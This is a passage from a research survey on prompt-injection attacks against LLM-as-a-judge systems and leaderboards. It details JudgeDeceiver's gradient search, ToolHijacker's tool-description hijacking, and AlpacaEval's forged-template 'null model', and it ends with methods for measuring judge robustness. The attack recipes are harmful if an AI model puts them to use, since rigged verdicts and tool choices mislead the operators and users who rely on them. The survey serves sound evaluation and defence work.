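1. For each position in the injected text, list the K tokens with the largest predicted fall in the loss.
2. Make a batch of trial texts. In each one, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random choice from that position's list.
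3. Run the judge on every trial text, compute the actual loss, and keep the text with the lowest one.

The third step is necessary because the estimate is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. Shi and colleagues allowed 600 rounds. They adapted this search from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method for finding text that makes chatbots comply with harmful requests.

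The search is slow because the attacker has to compute the loss with their answer in every position on every practice list. With three lists of five answers, that means 15 losses for each trial text. Shi and colleagues therefore tested only 20 questions, which they chose by hand. Ten came from MT-Bench and ten from LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer follows its instructions and the other doesn't, though it may seem to. They ran a separate search for each question, so a website owner using this method would have to decide in advance which query to target.

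### Results on two open judges

The real rival answers came from ten language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several Llama 2 models. Shi and colleagues selected 50 good answers to each question and had the judges compare each with the attacker's answer in both orders. Without injected text, the judges picked the honest answer in roughly 86 to 99.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

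With JudgeDeceiver's text added, the attacker's answer won 88 to 89 percent of comparisons on OpenChat-3.5 and 91 to 93 percent on Mistral-7B. With text from the original GCG search, it won only about 30 percent on OpenChat-3.5 and 40 percent on Mistral-7B. With a hand-written sentence, it won about 10 and 20 percent. That sentence was a weak baseline, though, because it praised the answer's clear wording but contained no command to the judge or forged ending.

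The methods differ more when each pair is judged in both orders. With JudgeDeceiver, the attacker's answer won in both orders 79 to 81 percent of the time on OpenChat-3.5 and 83 to 87 percent on Mistral-7B. The hand-written sentence had a success rate of 18.8 percent on Mistral-7B and LLMBar, but the attacker's answer won in both orders only 0.2 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same pairs, it won about 37 percent of them in only one order. The sentence seems to have tipped comparisons in which the judge already leaned towards one position. Recording a tie whenever the two orders disagree would remove almost all of the hand-written sentence's wins and leave most of JudgeDeceiver's.

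Some of the 20 questions were too easy for the attacker. On one LLMBar question, Mistral-7B chose the attacker's answer half the time even without injected text. On one MT-Bench question, the attacker's answer was much longer than its rivals, and both judges may have favoured it for its length.

Shi and colleagues also tested variations of the attack on a single question, with Mistral-7B as the judge. Without injected text, the attacker's answer won 1 percent of the time.

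| Version of the attack | Success rate | Wins in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 97% | 94% |
| No whole-verdict loss | 87% | 78% |
| No label loss | 84% | 72% |
| No natural-text loss | 98% | 96% |
| Search starts from 20 exclamation marks, not 20 copies of "correct" | 70% | 40% |
| Injected text before the answer, not after it | 94% | 90% |

Testing fifty rivals in two orders gives only 100 trials, so differences of a few points mean little. The natural-text loss barely reduced the attack's success, but the resulting text was less natural than the name suggests. In the example that Shi and colleagues print, the text found without this loss is a jumble of symbols and code fragments, while the text found with it is mostly English words that don't form a sensible sentence.

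The starting text had the largest effect in the table. Starting from the hand-written sentence gave a success rate of 81 percent, even though the loss began lower and fell faster than with the other two starting texts. Shi and colleagues suspect that this search got stuck at a text that no single swap could improve, although a better text existed. A low success rate can therefore result from a poor search rather than a robust judge.

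The attacker doesn't need to know the exact number of rival answers, but it helps to practise on lists at least as long as the real one. When the attacker practised on lists of four answers for the same question, the attack won 98 to 100 percent of the time against lists of two, three or four. Against a list of five, its success rate fell to 79 percent, but practising on lists of five brought it back to at least 99 percent. Longer practice lists take more memory and computing time, which limits how long they can be.

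According to the abstract of the conference version, JudgeDeceiver also worked in case studies of search, preference labelling for RLAIF and tool selection, and was much more effective than hand-written injections and adapted jailbreak methods. The abstract also describes three detectors as insufficient: known-answer detection and two based on perplexity.

### Suffixes aimed at the verdict or the reasoning

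The search by Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot that changed just over 30 percent of verdicts on two small judges also used GCG. They published it in 2025, and their attacker has an easier task than JudgeDeceiver's in one respect. The formula they optimise includes the actual rival answer, and the attacker's answer is always the second of two. If *a* is the rival and *b* the attacker's answer, the search maximises

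P(B | q, a, b ⊕ s) − P(A | q, a, b ⊕ s)

Maloyan and colleagues call this the Comparative Undermining Attack. In tests on MT-Bench questions and answers for which people had already picked a winner, it succeeded 31.2 percent of the time on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 32.4 percent on Falcon3-3B-Instruct.

Their other attack targets the explanation that a judge writes along with its verdict. The search looks for a suffix (text added at the end of the answer) that makes favourable words such as "coherent" and "accurate" more likely in the explanation and unfavourable ones such as "irrelevant" less likely. Its objective also includes the probability of the attacker's label:

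Σ P(favourable word in explanation) − Σ P(unfavourable word in explanation) + P(B)

This Justification Manipulation Attack succeeded 15.2 percent of the time on Qwen and 16.7 percent on Falcon, about half the rate of the direct attack. Maloyan and colleagues attribute the lower rate to its less direct, more complex objective. The suffix has to influence many words, and a judge can call one answer coherent and still prefer the other. But the attack could be harder for an operator to notice, because a successful suffix may also produce an explanation that seems to justify the verdict.

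### Why the success rates differ

JudgeDeceiver's success rate of about 90 percent is nearly three times that of the direct attack in the later study by Maloyan and colleagues. Both groups used gradients from open models, so access to the weights can't explain the difference. Neither can knowledge of the rival answers, because the attacker in the later study optimised against the real rival and in a known position.

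The two studies count success differently, which probably explains some of the gap. Shi and colleagues count every comparison that the attacker's answer wins. Maloyan and colleagues count only verdicts that the suffix changed in the attacker's favour, and divide by all attempts. If the attacker's answer would win 20 of 100 comparisons without the injected text and wins 90 with it, the success rate is 90 percent by the first measure and at most 70 percent by the second, assuming that all 100 count as attempts and the attack loses none of the original 20. The choice of measure matters more for pairs of ordinary answers than for answers that almost always lose without the injected text.

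The judges were also different models, and a 3-billion-parameter judge isn't necessarily easier to attack than a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge may follow all instructions less closely, including the attacker's.

My best guess at the largest factor would be the search itself, were it not for one awkward result.

The evidence conflicts on whether JudgeDeceiver's extra loss terms, practice lists and changes of position account for most of its advantage. The original GCG search succeeded 30 to 40 percent of the time in Shi and colleagues' tests, close to the 31 to 32 percent that Maloyan and colleagues got from a similar search, which suggests that these additions do account for most of it. But when Maloyan and colleagues ran JudgeDeceiver on their own two judges, it succeeded only 22.8 and 24.1 percent of the time, less often than their direct attack.

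It isn't clear that the later test used the same method as the 2024 paper. The later paper describes JudgeDeceiver as a set of universal templates that needs neither the judge's internal parameters nor a separate search for each case. The 2024 paper describes a gradient search through the judge for each question. If the later test applied fixed templates to every question, its results are weak evidence of what the full search would have achieved.

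### Judges with closed weights

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their main models, so an outsider can't compute gradients through them. Maloyan and colleagues write that GCG needs only a judge's output probabilities, but GCG's gradient step needs the weights, and they tested no closed judge. An attacker can instead find the text on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one, which is called transfer. For judges that score answers, *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina et al., 2024) reports short phrases that could push scores to the maximum on models not used in the search.

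The closest test for choices between several candidates involves software tools. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that retrieve the five tool descriptions most similar to a request, then have a language model choose one. With JudgeDeceiver's text, GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool in 27 percent of trials on one benchmark and 28 percent on the other. Conference slides by Shi and colleagues give 30 and 26 percent for the same comparison. These rates may understate transfer, because JudgeDeceiver isn't designed to get a description retrieved, and GPT-4o saw only the retrieved descriptions.

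The same paper introduces ToolHijacker, which uses JudgeDeceiver's search to win the choice and a different method to get the description retrieved. Its attacker can't see the real requests, the competing tools or the target model, and can't send that model any queries. The attacker instead practises with five invented requests, each with four stand-in tools, and computes gradients on Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Across 700 requests per benchmark, the resulting descriptions got the attacker's tool chosen at these rates:

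| Model choosing the tool | MetaTool benchmark | ToolBench benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (used in the search) | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 79% | 70% |

A malicious description has two parts, one written to resemble the user's request and one optimised to be chosen. On a single task with GPT-4o, the first part alone was always retrieved but never chosen. The second part alone was retrieved 99 percent of the time and chosen 16 percent of the time. Together they were chosen 95 percent of the time. The optimised text transferred much better when it came with a relevant description, so it may help an attacker who can add it to an answer that is already on topic.

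The attack also works without gradients. In this version, one language model writes variants of the text, an open model tries them on all the practice requests, and the most successful go into the next round. With Llama-3.3-70B in both roles, Shi and colleagues reached 96 and 85 percent on GPT-4o, slightly more than with gradients.

These rates probably overstate what the same search could do to a judge that compares answers. An agent picks a tool by name, and the attacker chose that name, so the attacker can inject text that requests the tool directly. In a list of answers, each answer's label depends on its position, which the attacker doesn't know. The target models also date from 2024 or earlier. The experiments do show that an attacker can prepare text on an open model, without seeing the competing options, and use it to get a closed model to choose their option.

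## How did a fixed answer that ignores every question reach the top of leaderboards?

JudgeDeceiver needs a separate search for every question, so an attacker would need 805 searches to use it on AlpacaEval. In October 2024, Zheng and colleagues found a single text that works on all 805 questions. They submitted a "null model", a few lines of code that return this text for every question. Although the text answers none of the questions, it got a higher length-controlled win rate than any real model on the leaderboard at the time, with GPT-4-1106-Preview as the judge.

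The attacker in this study can't see the judge's weights and doesn't know the benchmark's questions, but knows the template and can send prompts to the judge through its developer's paid service. Someone entering the real leaderboard would also know the questions, since AlpacaEval publishes them along with the template.

### Praise and plain commands

Zheng and colleagues first had ChatGPT write texts meant to persuade the judge to give a good verdict. Some included praise for their own accuracy and clarity, and others cited invented grading guidelines. All of them had win rates below 1 percent, and a plain order to reply "M" had a win rate of 0.0 percent.

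Three earlier attacks, adapted to the null model, scored no higher than 0.6 percent. One of them was JudgeDeceiver, but this wasn't a fair test of the original method, because Zheng and colleagues had to replace its gradient search with random changes and the optimised text wasn't attached to a real answer.

### A forged comparison inside the answer

The text that worked imitates the AlpacaEval template. It seems to close its own answer field, then adds an instruction to ignore the outputs above and a new question requesting no output. Two forged records with empty answers follow, "M" first and "m" second, the reverse of the real order. The text stops partway through the last record, so the template's own quotation marks complete it.

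AlpacaEval's software puts the two answers in random order, according to Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a copy of the benchmark's documentation, so the text has to win from either position in the prompt. The judge reads the following in each case.

| Step | Submission in the second record, "M" | Submission in the first record, "m" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real question | Real question |
| 2 | Record "m": the rival's real answer | Record "m": forged closing marks |
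| 3 | Record "M": forged closing marks | Forged question that asks for no output |
| 4 | Forged question that asks for no output | Forged record "M": empty |
| 5 | Forged record "M": empty | Forged record "m": empty |
| 6 | Forged record "m": empty | Record "M": the rival's real answer |
| 7 | Real tail instruction | Real tail instruction |
| Verdict the attacker wants | "M" | "m" |

Suppose the submission is in the second record. Just above the real closing instruction to choose the best output, the judge sees two empty answers to a question that required no answer. The two are equally good, so the judge's position bias leads it to choose the first one, "M".

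If the submission is in the first record, the rival's real answer comes after the forged pair. It carries the identifier "M", which the forgery has already used, so it seems to replace M's empty answer with a full reply to a request for nothing. Since "m" has done as asked, the judge picks "m", which is again the attacker's label.

This attack depends on the tail instruction, the operator's closing request for a verdict, which would normally weaken a forged ending. The injected text never names a winner, so that the judge applies the operator's request to the forged comparison. Judging the answers in both orders doesn't expose the attack, because the text is built to win under whichever label it gets.

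This account of how the judge reads the prompt is Zheng and colleagues' interpretation. They could not look inside GPT-4, but their tests of simpler forgeries support this reading. A forgery with none of the template's headings had a length-controlled win rate of 16.9 percent. Adding the heading and introductory sentence for the forged outputs raised this to 38.8 percent, and the full imitation reached 76.8 percent. All three versions tell the judge to ignore what came before, so the gains seem to come from copying the template more closely.

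### Improving the text by trial and error

Zheng and colleagues then added a prefix, a string of tokens placed before the forged structure, and improved it by random search. The loss to minimise is

L(s) = −Σⱼ log P(null model's label | judge prompt j with prefix *s*)

where the sum runs over judge prompts built from several questions. The prefix therefore has to work on all of them at once. Each step of the search is simple.

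1. Pick a position in the prefix at random and replace its token with a random one from the vocabulary.
2. Query the judge on every prompt and add up the losses.
3. Keep the change if the total is no higher than the best so far.

This search needs far less access to the judge than JudgeDeceiver's does. The attacker only has to see the probability the judge assigns to each label, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses such probabilities from GPT-4. The search tuned the prefix on practice questions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, rather than on the benchmark's questions.

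The search was also cheap. For AlpacaEval it used 10 questions and 384 steps, which makes 3,840 judge calls, or twice that if it tested every question with the two answers in both orders. A full run of the benchmark's 805 comparisons costs under $10 in OpenAI fees, according to its documentation. At a similar price per call, the whole search would have cost less than $100 either way.

### Results on three benchmarks

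The same judge, GPT-4-1106-Preview, graded the null model on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench. Each benchmark has its own template, so Zheng and colleagues wrote a different fixed text for each. The last column gives the best result by a real model before October 2024.

| Benchmark | Questions | Forged structure | With searched prefix | Best real model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 805 | 76.8% | 86.5% | 78.5% |
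| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 805 | 59.5% | 76.9% | 77.6% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 500 | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 80 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null model leads AlpacaEval only after the correction for length. On raw win rate, it finished just behind the best real model. AlpacaEval makes this correction because judges tend to favour long answers. According to the documentation, asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its raw win rate from 50 to 64 percent, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 23 percent. The correction estimates what the win rate would be without the effect of length, and it raised the null model's win rate because the model's text is short.

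AlpacaEval 2.0 calculates the raw win rate by averaging the probabilities that the judge gives to the submission's label. If each comparison instead counts as either a win or a loss, the null model won 84.0 percent of comparisons.

Both AlpacaEval figures for the best real model come from entries that the benchmark's maintainers had not verified. The best verified entry had a length-controlled win rate of 57.5 percent, well below what the null model achieved even without the searched prefix. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the 0.4-point lead is smaller than the margin of error, so the null model effectively tied for first place.

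Arena-Hard-Auto's judge has to answer the real question itself before giving a verdict. The forged text gets around this step by supplying a finished verdict of a tie for the original comparison, then presenting a new question with instructions to skip the answer and explanation.

MT-Bench scores each answer separately, so the forged text has no rival answer to replace. Instead, it ends its own answer early, adds a new question that requires printing nothing, and opens an empty answer to it. The empty answer satisfies the forged question, and the judge's scores averaged 9.55 out of 10 on the first turn of each conversation. Forged structure therefore also works on a single answer, at least with this judge.

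### Other judges from the same period

Zheng and colleagues tested the AlpacaEval attack on several other judge models. They searched for a new prefix for each open judge, but for GPT-3.5-Turbo they reused the text they had made for GPT-4.

| Judge | Forged structure | With searched prefix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.9% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.4% | 95.1% |
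| Mistral-7B | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.1% | 95.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 (text made for GPT-4) | 13.5% | 0.4% |

The forged structure alone barely worked on the open judges. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models are worse than GPT-4 at following instructions, and so less likely to follow forged ones. The structure may also exploit habits specific to GPT-4. For example, Llama-3-70B tends to pick the last answer, so the tie between two empty answers should go to "m", which is the wrong label when the submission is in the second record. The structure did raise the submission's chances with that judge when the submission came first, where the trick doesn't rely on a tie, but it still won almost no comparisons overall.

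The searched prefix made up for this on every open judge, though the search on the Llama judges ran for 8,192 steps, compared with 384 on GPT-4. The search also made the text specific to one judge: the prefix that helped with GPT-4 cut the win rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo from 13.5 to 0.4 percent. An attacker would therefore want to know which judge a leaderboard uses, and operators of public leaderboards generally disclose this.

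### What it means for real leaderboard entries

The null model's output file contains 805 identical answers made of brackets, code fragments and a forged template, so anyone who opened it would see the problem at once. AlpacaEval asks contributors to upload their answers along with their scores so that readers can check them. The study is a proof of concept and gives no evidence that any real entrant cheated, but it does show that a model could get a top win rate from this judge without answering any of the questions.

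A dishonest developer would probably hide the text in real answers. Zheng and colleagues tried adding it to the end of answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with the two Llama models as judges. The win rates rose above 90 percent as the search went on. A quick look at the beginning of each answer wouldn't reveal the added text, because only the last few lines would look abnormal. Checking for passages that repeat across many answers would reveal it, since the added text is always the same.

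Some ways of raising a judge's scores leave no such trace. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model to write preambles that another model uses when answering. The preambles raised the judges' scores, and the effect mostly carried over to judges the attacker hadn't trained against. Human evaluators marked these answers as manipulated almost as rarely as ordinary ones. Because the answers contain no forged structure, it's harder to say when tailoring them to a judge becomes cheating.

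Returning to human votes would stop the null model, but it wouldn't make a leaderboard safe from manipulation. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates from an offline simulation that an attacker could change Chatbot Arena's rankings with roughly a thousand votes if the site had no protection against bots.

### How the maintainers responded

In a public request, *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (xszheng2020, 2024), Zheng's team asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to add the null model to the leaderboard. Yann Dubois, one of the maintainers, asked whether the team had trained the text on the benchmark's own questions. He wrote that he wouldn't normally accept such an entry, but he saw value in telling people about the problem. The team replied that they had used only outside questions and had followed the benchmark's rules, which they thought might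 make their entry more legitimate than some trained models.

On October 23, 2024, Dubois accepted the entry on two conditions. Its name had to include the word "adversarial", and the team had to publish the fixed text in the project's files so that people could find it. Nobody in the discussion proposed changing the judge or its template.

AlpacaEval already had a check in which a maintainer generates a model's answers and runs the evaluation. The maintainers offer it only for models in the top five because they lack the resources to check every entry. The check confirms that the answers come from the submitted model. But a model that adds injected text to its answers would still do so when a maintainer ran it, so someone would also have to read the answers to catch it. The documentation also warns against relying on the benchmark for important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

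GPT-4-1106-Preview, the judge that the null model fooled, is still in use. EvalScope, a toolkit that runs many benchmarks, lists it as the default judge for AlpacaEval in its *alpaca_eval* documentation. AlpacaEval seems to be inactive. OpenTrain's *length controlled alpacaeval*, a page that tracks research code, recorded in August 2026 that nobody had updated the project for 358 days. Arena-Hard-Auto did get a version 2.0, which appears in LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*, but it isn't clear that the null model influenced the release.

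### Tests on later judges

No one seems to have published a retest of the original text on a leading judge from 2025 or 2026. The text did poorly on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which suggests that it would need a new prefix, and perhaps a new structure, for each judge.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a rerun. It tested 15 attacks, including the null model's search method, on four open judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters that were grading translations. As a group, the attacks that search a vocabulary for useful tokens moved the judges' scores against the attacker on average, even after a correction for changes in the quality of the text. Each search had a fixed budget, so a longer one might have done better.

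Hand-written forgeries worked much better on some judges than on others. Li, Xu and colleagues tested one that makes the judge's task look already finished. With the Arena-Hard prompt, Mistral-7B failed to choose the correct translation in 96 percent of comparisons, counting both answer orders. The failure rate was 39 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, 3 percent for OpenChat-3.5 and zero for Llama-3.1-8B. But with a judge prompt from Google's Vertex service, Llama's rate rose to 73 percent, while Mistral's fell to 49 percent. No judge or template was safest in every combination, so a result from one pairing is weak evidence about another.

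Some newer closed judges accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o marked a reply consisting only of punctuation as correct up to 35 percent of the time, and that OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were also susceptible to such minimal replies. This weakness differs from the one the fixed answer exploited, because these judges were marking single answers as right or wrong and the replies didn't forge any part of the prompt. An operator could catch both weaknesses by submitting a few worthless answers and checking that the judge rejects them.

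## How vulnerable are the judge models in use in 2026?

The leading closed models of 2026 almost always ignore a simple note asking for a better verdict. Some smaller or faster judges are swayed by the same note in a quarter to three quarters of the cases they would otherwise get right. But the published tests of current models use a few fixed texts, and no one seems to have run a search like JudgeDeceiver's against these models. A judge's measured vulnerability also depends on what the study counts as a successful attack.

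### One set of verdicts, three success rates

Suppose a tester gives a judge 200 pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse one. The judge picks the better answer in 160 pairs and the worse one in 40. The tester then injects text into every worse answer and runs the judge again. Of the 160 correct verdicts, 8 flip, and the 40 wrong ones stay wrong.

| What the study counts | Calculation | Success rate |
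|---|---|---|
| Reversals, as a share of correct verdicts | 8 / 160 | 5% |
| Reversals, as a share of all pairs | 8 / 200 | 4% |
| Pairs in which the worse answer won | 48 / 200 | 24% |

A study could honestly report any of these figures. The 24 percent includes 40 mistakes that the judge made without any attack, so readers need the 20 percent baseline to interpret it. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injection into long texts, reports such a baseline. When the small open model deepseek-llm-7b-chat summarized email, it met the attacker's goal 2 percent of the time without injected text and 79 percent when injected text falsely claimed authority.

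The 5 percent figure has a different weakness. It excludes verdicts that change from wrong to right, and it can include random changes that the injected text didn't cause. A judge that flipped a coin would get about 100 of the 200 pairs right, then get about half of those wrong on a second run even with no injected text, which would be measured as a 50 percent attack success rate.

Some studies define a successful attack in more than one way. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) repeats Qian and colleagues' experiments on ranking passages. When the model compares two passages, the paper counts an attack as successful if the model reverses its preference. For longer lists, the model only has to put the attacker's passage first, which it might have done without the attack.

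Jailbreaks try to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests, and which model seems more vulnerable to them can depend on how researchers decide whether an attempt succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which a fixed rule put the success rate at 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attempts instead, the rates were 64 and 36 percent, reversing the order. Tests of judges that compare several answers in one prompt mostly avoid this problem because software can directly read the label of the answer the judge chose.

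### How to test a judge

A sound test needs several runs of the same pairs.

1. Measure clean accuracy, meaning how often the judge picks the better answer when there is no injected text. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, evaluated 21 judges and argue that plain agreement rates overstate a judge's ability because they don't correct for chance. If guessing would be right half the time, a judge with 80 percent accuracy is only 60 percent of the way from guessing to perfection: (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.
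2. Run each pair in both orders, with and without the injected text. Otherwise the judge's position bias can hide or imitate an effect.
3. Put the text in the worse answer, so that a win for that answer can't be an honest one. A further run with the text in the better answer shows whether the judge simply penalizes any answer that contains it.
4. Keep the rest of the judge prompt identical, and add a control run with harmless text of the same length.
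5. Compare the verdicts pair by pair.

The last step matters because most verdicts don't change, and McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the verdict did. In the example, all 8 changes favoured the attacker. If the text had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 8 going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁸, or about 0.8 percent. In a test that compared only the totals, 160 and 152 correct out of 200, the difference would not be statistically significant.

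*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes advice on auditing judges that Google issued in October 2026. Google recommends repeating each evaluation to check that scores are stable, comparing the judge with human experts using measures that correct for chance, and running at least two different models on the same output. Lagonsin mentions no test with injected text. A judge could pass the first two checks and still be easy to attack. If an injected note sways it every time, its verdicts are stable, and its agreement with experts on ordinary answers doesn't show how it handles the note. A second model could reveal the problem, but only if the same text didn't sway it too.

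### Current judges and a note to the evaluator

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports a test that follows most of these steps. It covers Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 from OpenAI with and without reasoning, and Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. These are generative judges, which write out their verdicts.

The study also covers 14 decision models, a newer and cheaper kind of judge. A decision model takes a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option without generating any text. The company TypeSafe introduced the first of them, Jev, in September 2026.

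For the injection test, Subramanian took 150 pairs from JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognize correct answers, and 150 from LLMBar, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues also used. Each incorrect answer got one of three endings:

- a note to the evaluator, which claimed that the answer matched a reference solution and should be rated as better
- a forged system message ordering the judge to select the answer
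- a plain statement that the writer had double-checked the answer

Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, and the final verdict was the average of the two results. An injection succeeded if it reversed a correct verdict, as in the 5 percent figure above. Every judge had instructions to treat the answers as data and to ignore any instructions or claims about grading inside them.

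The last four judges in this table are decision models.

| Judge | Clean accuracy on JudgeBench | Reversed by note | Reversed by forged system message | Reversed by plain statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 5.0% |
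| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.6% | 77.3% | 42.8% | not reported |
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Mercury-Decide | 79.7% | 49.0% | 1.2% | 3.2% |

With 300 pairs, 0.4 percent is a single verdict and 2.3 percent is five or six. Some of these could be noise. Subramanian counted unreadable replies and failed calls as wrong, which affected 0.74 percent of Haiku's calls. He also didn't repeat the generative judges' runs to see how often their verdicts change between identical runs. The differences among the four closed judges are therefore too small to rank them.

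Qwen3.5-4B, by contrast, picked the better answer in about two thirds of clean pairs, and the note reversed more than three quarters of those correct verdicts. If the note left the model's original mistakes unchanged, the worse answer would have won about 85 percent of comparisons.

The note reversed 0 to 4.7 percent of correct verdicts by five of the 14 decision models, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the closed generative judges. For the other nine, it reversed 16.7 to 49.0 percent. Assessing each answer separately against a checklist lowered the rate for most of the vulnerable models. Developers may want to use these cheap judges to pick the best of many samples or for reinforcement learning, in which a policy can learn by itself what sways the judge. Subramanian advises measuring a model's resistance before using it on text from an optimizer or a user.

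A judge's accuracy on answers without injected text did little to predict whether such text would sway it. Mercury-Decide was more accurate than Haiku on both benchmarks, yet the note reversed 49.0 percent of its correct verdicts, compared with 2.3 percent of Haiku's. Testing with only one injected text would also have been misleading. Mercury-Decide looks safer than DReX-Max when only the forged system message is tested, but the note never swayed DReX-Max.

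The order of the answers still affects some of these judges. Swapping the answers changed 29.3 percent of Haiku's verdicts on JudgeBench, far more than the note reversed, so position bias is a bigger risk than this note for an operator who uses Haiku in only one order. Swapping changed 9.7 percent of GPT-5.6's verdicts without reasoning and 1.4 percent with it.

### Why Haiku became more accurate under attack

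With the note in place, Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6 to 88.1 percent. Subramanian suggests that the judge treated the note as evidence against the answer that contained it.

If these percentages cover all 300 pairs, Haiku went from about 224 correct verdicts to about 264. The note also reversed about 5 verdicts that had been right, so it must have corrected about 45 of Haiku's 76 original mistakes. The attacker lost ground overall, since the worse answer won 25.4 percent of pairs before the attack and 11.9 percent after it. The other two ways of counting can give a very different impression. Taken alone, the 2.3 percent of correct verdicts that the note reversed would suggest a weak but real attack, and the worse answer's 11.9 percent win rate would suggest a stronger one.

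This test can't show whether Haiku became better at judging answers, because the note was always in the incorrect answer. A judge that rejected whichever answer had a note would have scored 100 percent.

In ordinary use, a good answer can contain an injected note. An answer about AI security might quote one as an example, and an answer that draws on a web page might copy one by accident. The test never put the note in a correct answer, so it doesn't show how many good answers Haiku would reject for this reason. An attacker might exploit a judge's suspicion of such notes by planting crude ones in web pages that a rival's model is likely to copy. This would be a sixth way to influence the verdict, and it would work best on judges that resist the other methods.

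### What the low rates don't cover

Subramanian wrote the three texts in advance and didn't adjust them to any judge. An adaptive attacker would keep changing the text until it worked. Someone who tested GPT-4-1106-Preview only with plain orders would have called it safe, but the null model's forged comparison fooled it.

The results are also limited because every judge received the rule about ignoring claims in the answers. The low rates therefore apply to models with that protection, and many real judge prompts, including AlpacaEval's, contain no such rule. A run without the rule would have shown how much of the resistance came from the models themselves.

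The judges also had to reply with only a verdict and a probability, and they never compared more than two answers in the injection test. The generative judges did not include any Google model or GPT-6, which was already available.

Another experiment in the same study suggests that closed judges are much easier to sway with text that doesn't mention grading. It used pairs from CALM, a collection of answers with added features that shouldn't affect a verdict. Adding a made-up book or web reference to the worse answer changed 27 to 33 percent of verdicts by the four closed judges. Making the worse answer longer changed only 3 to 6 percent, so random variation can't explain most of the effect of the made-up references.

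Those figures count changes in either direction. But the judges had picked the better answer in 85 to 89 percent of the original pairs, so a false reference could have improved their choice in only the remaining 11 to 15 percent. For each judge, at least 13 percent of all pairs must have switched to the worse answer. The CALM pairs differ from those in the injection test, and the better answer may be less obvious in them, so the two tests are only roughly comparable. An attacker facing a 2026 judge would still probably do better with a fake source than with a note to the evaluator.

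### Why other studies report higher rates

In a 2025 study, Li, Xu and colleagues tested 12 models using a framework they named RobustJudge. Two of the effective attacks were the Combined Attack, which strings together several hand-written tricks, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the injected text in response to the results. They also found previously unreported weaknesses in Alibaba's PAI, a commercial AI platform, so the problem isn't confined to small models that researchers run on their own computers.

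*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that the judge prompt's template can change results by up to 40 percentage points. If so, the rule in Subramanian's prompt could explain much of the gap between the two studies. The newer models and the simpler attacks could explain the rest, but neither study separates these effects.

Judges that grade one answer at a time are also still vulnerable. *Important You should give me full credits!* tested three attacks on automatic graders in June 2026. The attacks succeeded 56.9 percent of the time on average across five models and four datasets. Closed models generally resisted better than open ones. Claude otherwise resisted well but was vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the text with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants.

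PAIR did worse in that study than many-shot jailbreaking. The grader returned only a number, so the attacking model got no explanation of why an attempt had failed. A judge that replies with a single letter gives even less information, which may make it harder to attack this way. An attacker who can see the probabilities behind the letter gets much more information, as the null model's random search showed.

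Rates for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus need careful reading because recent publications repeat them, even though the models were released in 2023 and early 2024, respectively. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, from April 2026, gives 27 to 44 percent for these two judges and 50 to 68 percent for open models. The numbers seem to come from *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), which reports tests of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three open models with 50 prompts per condition.

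Maloyan's October 2026 thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, presents similar tests with 200 trials per model. That would match 50 prompts on each of the four tasks in the earlier paper, so these are probably the same experiments. Neither the review nor the thesis is evidence that a leading judge of late 2026 fails at least a quarter of the time.

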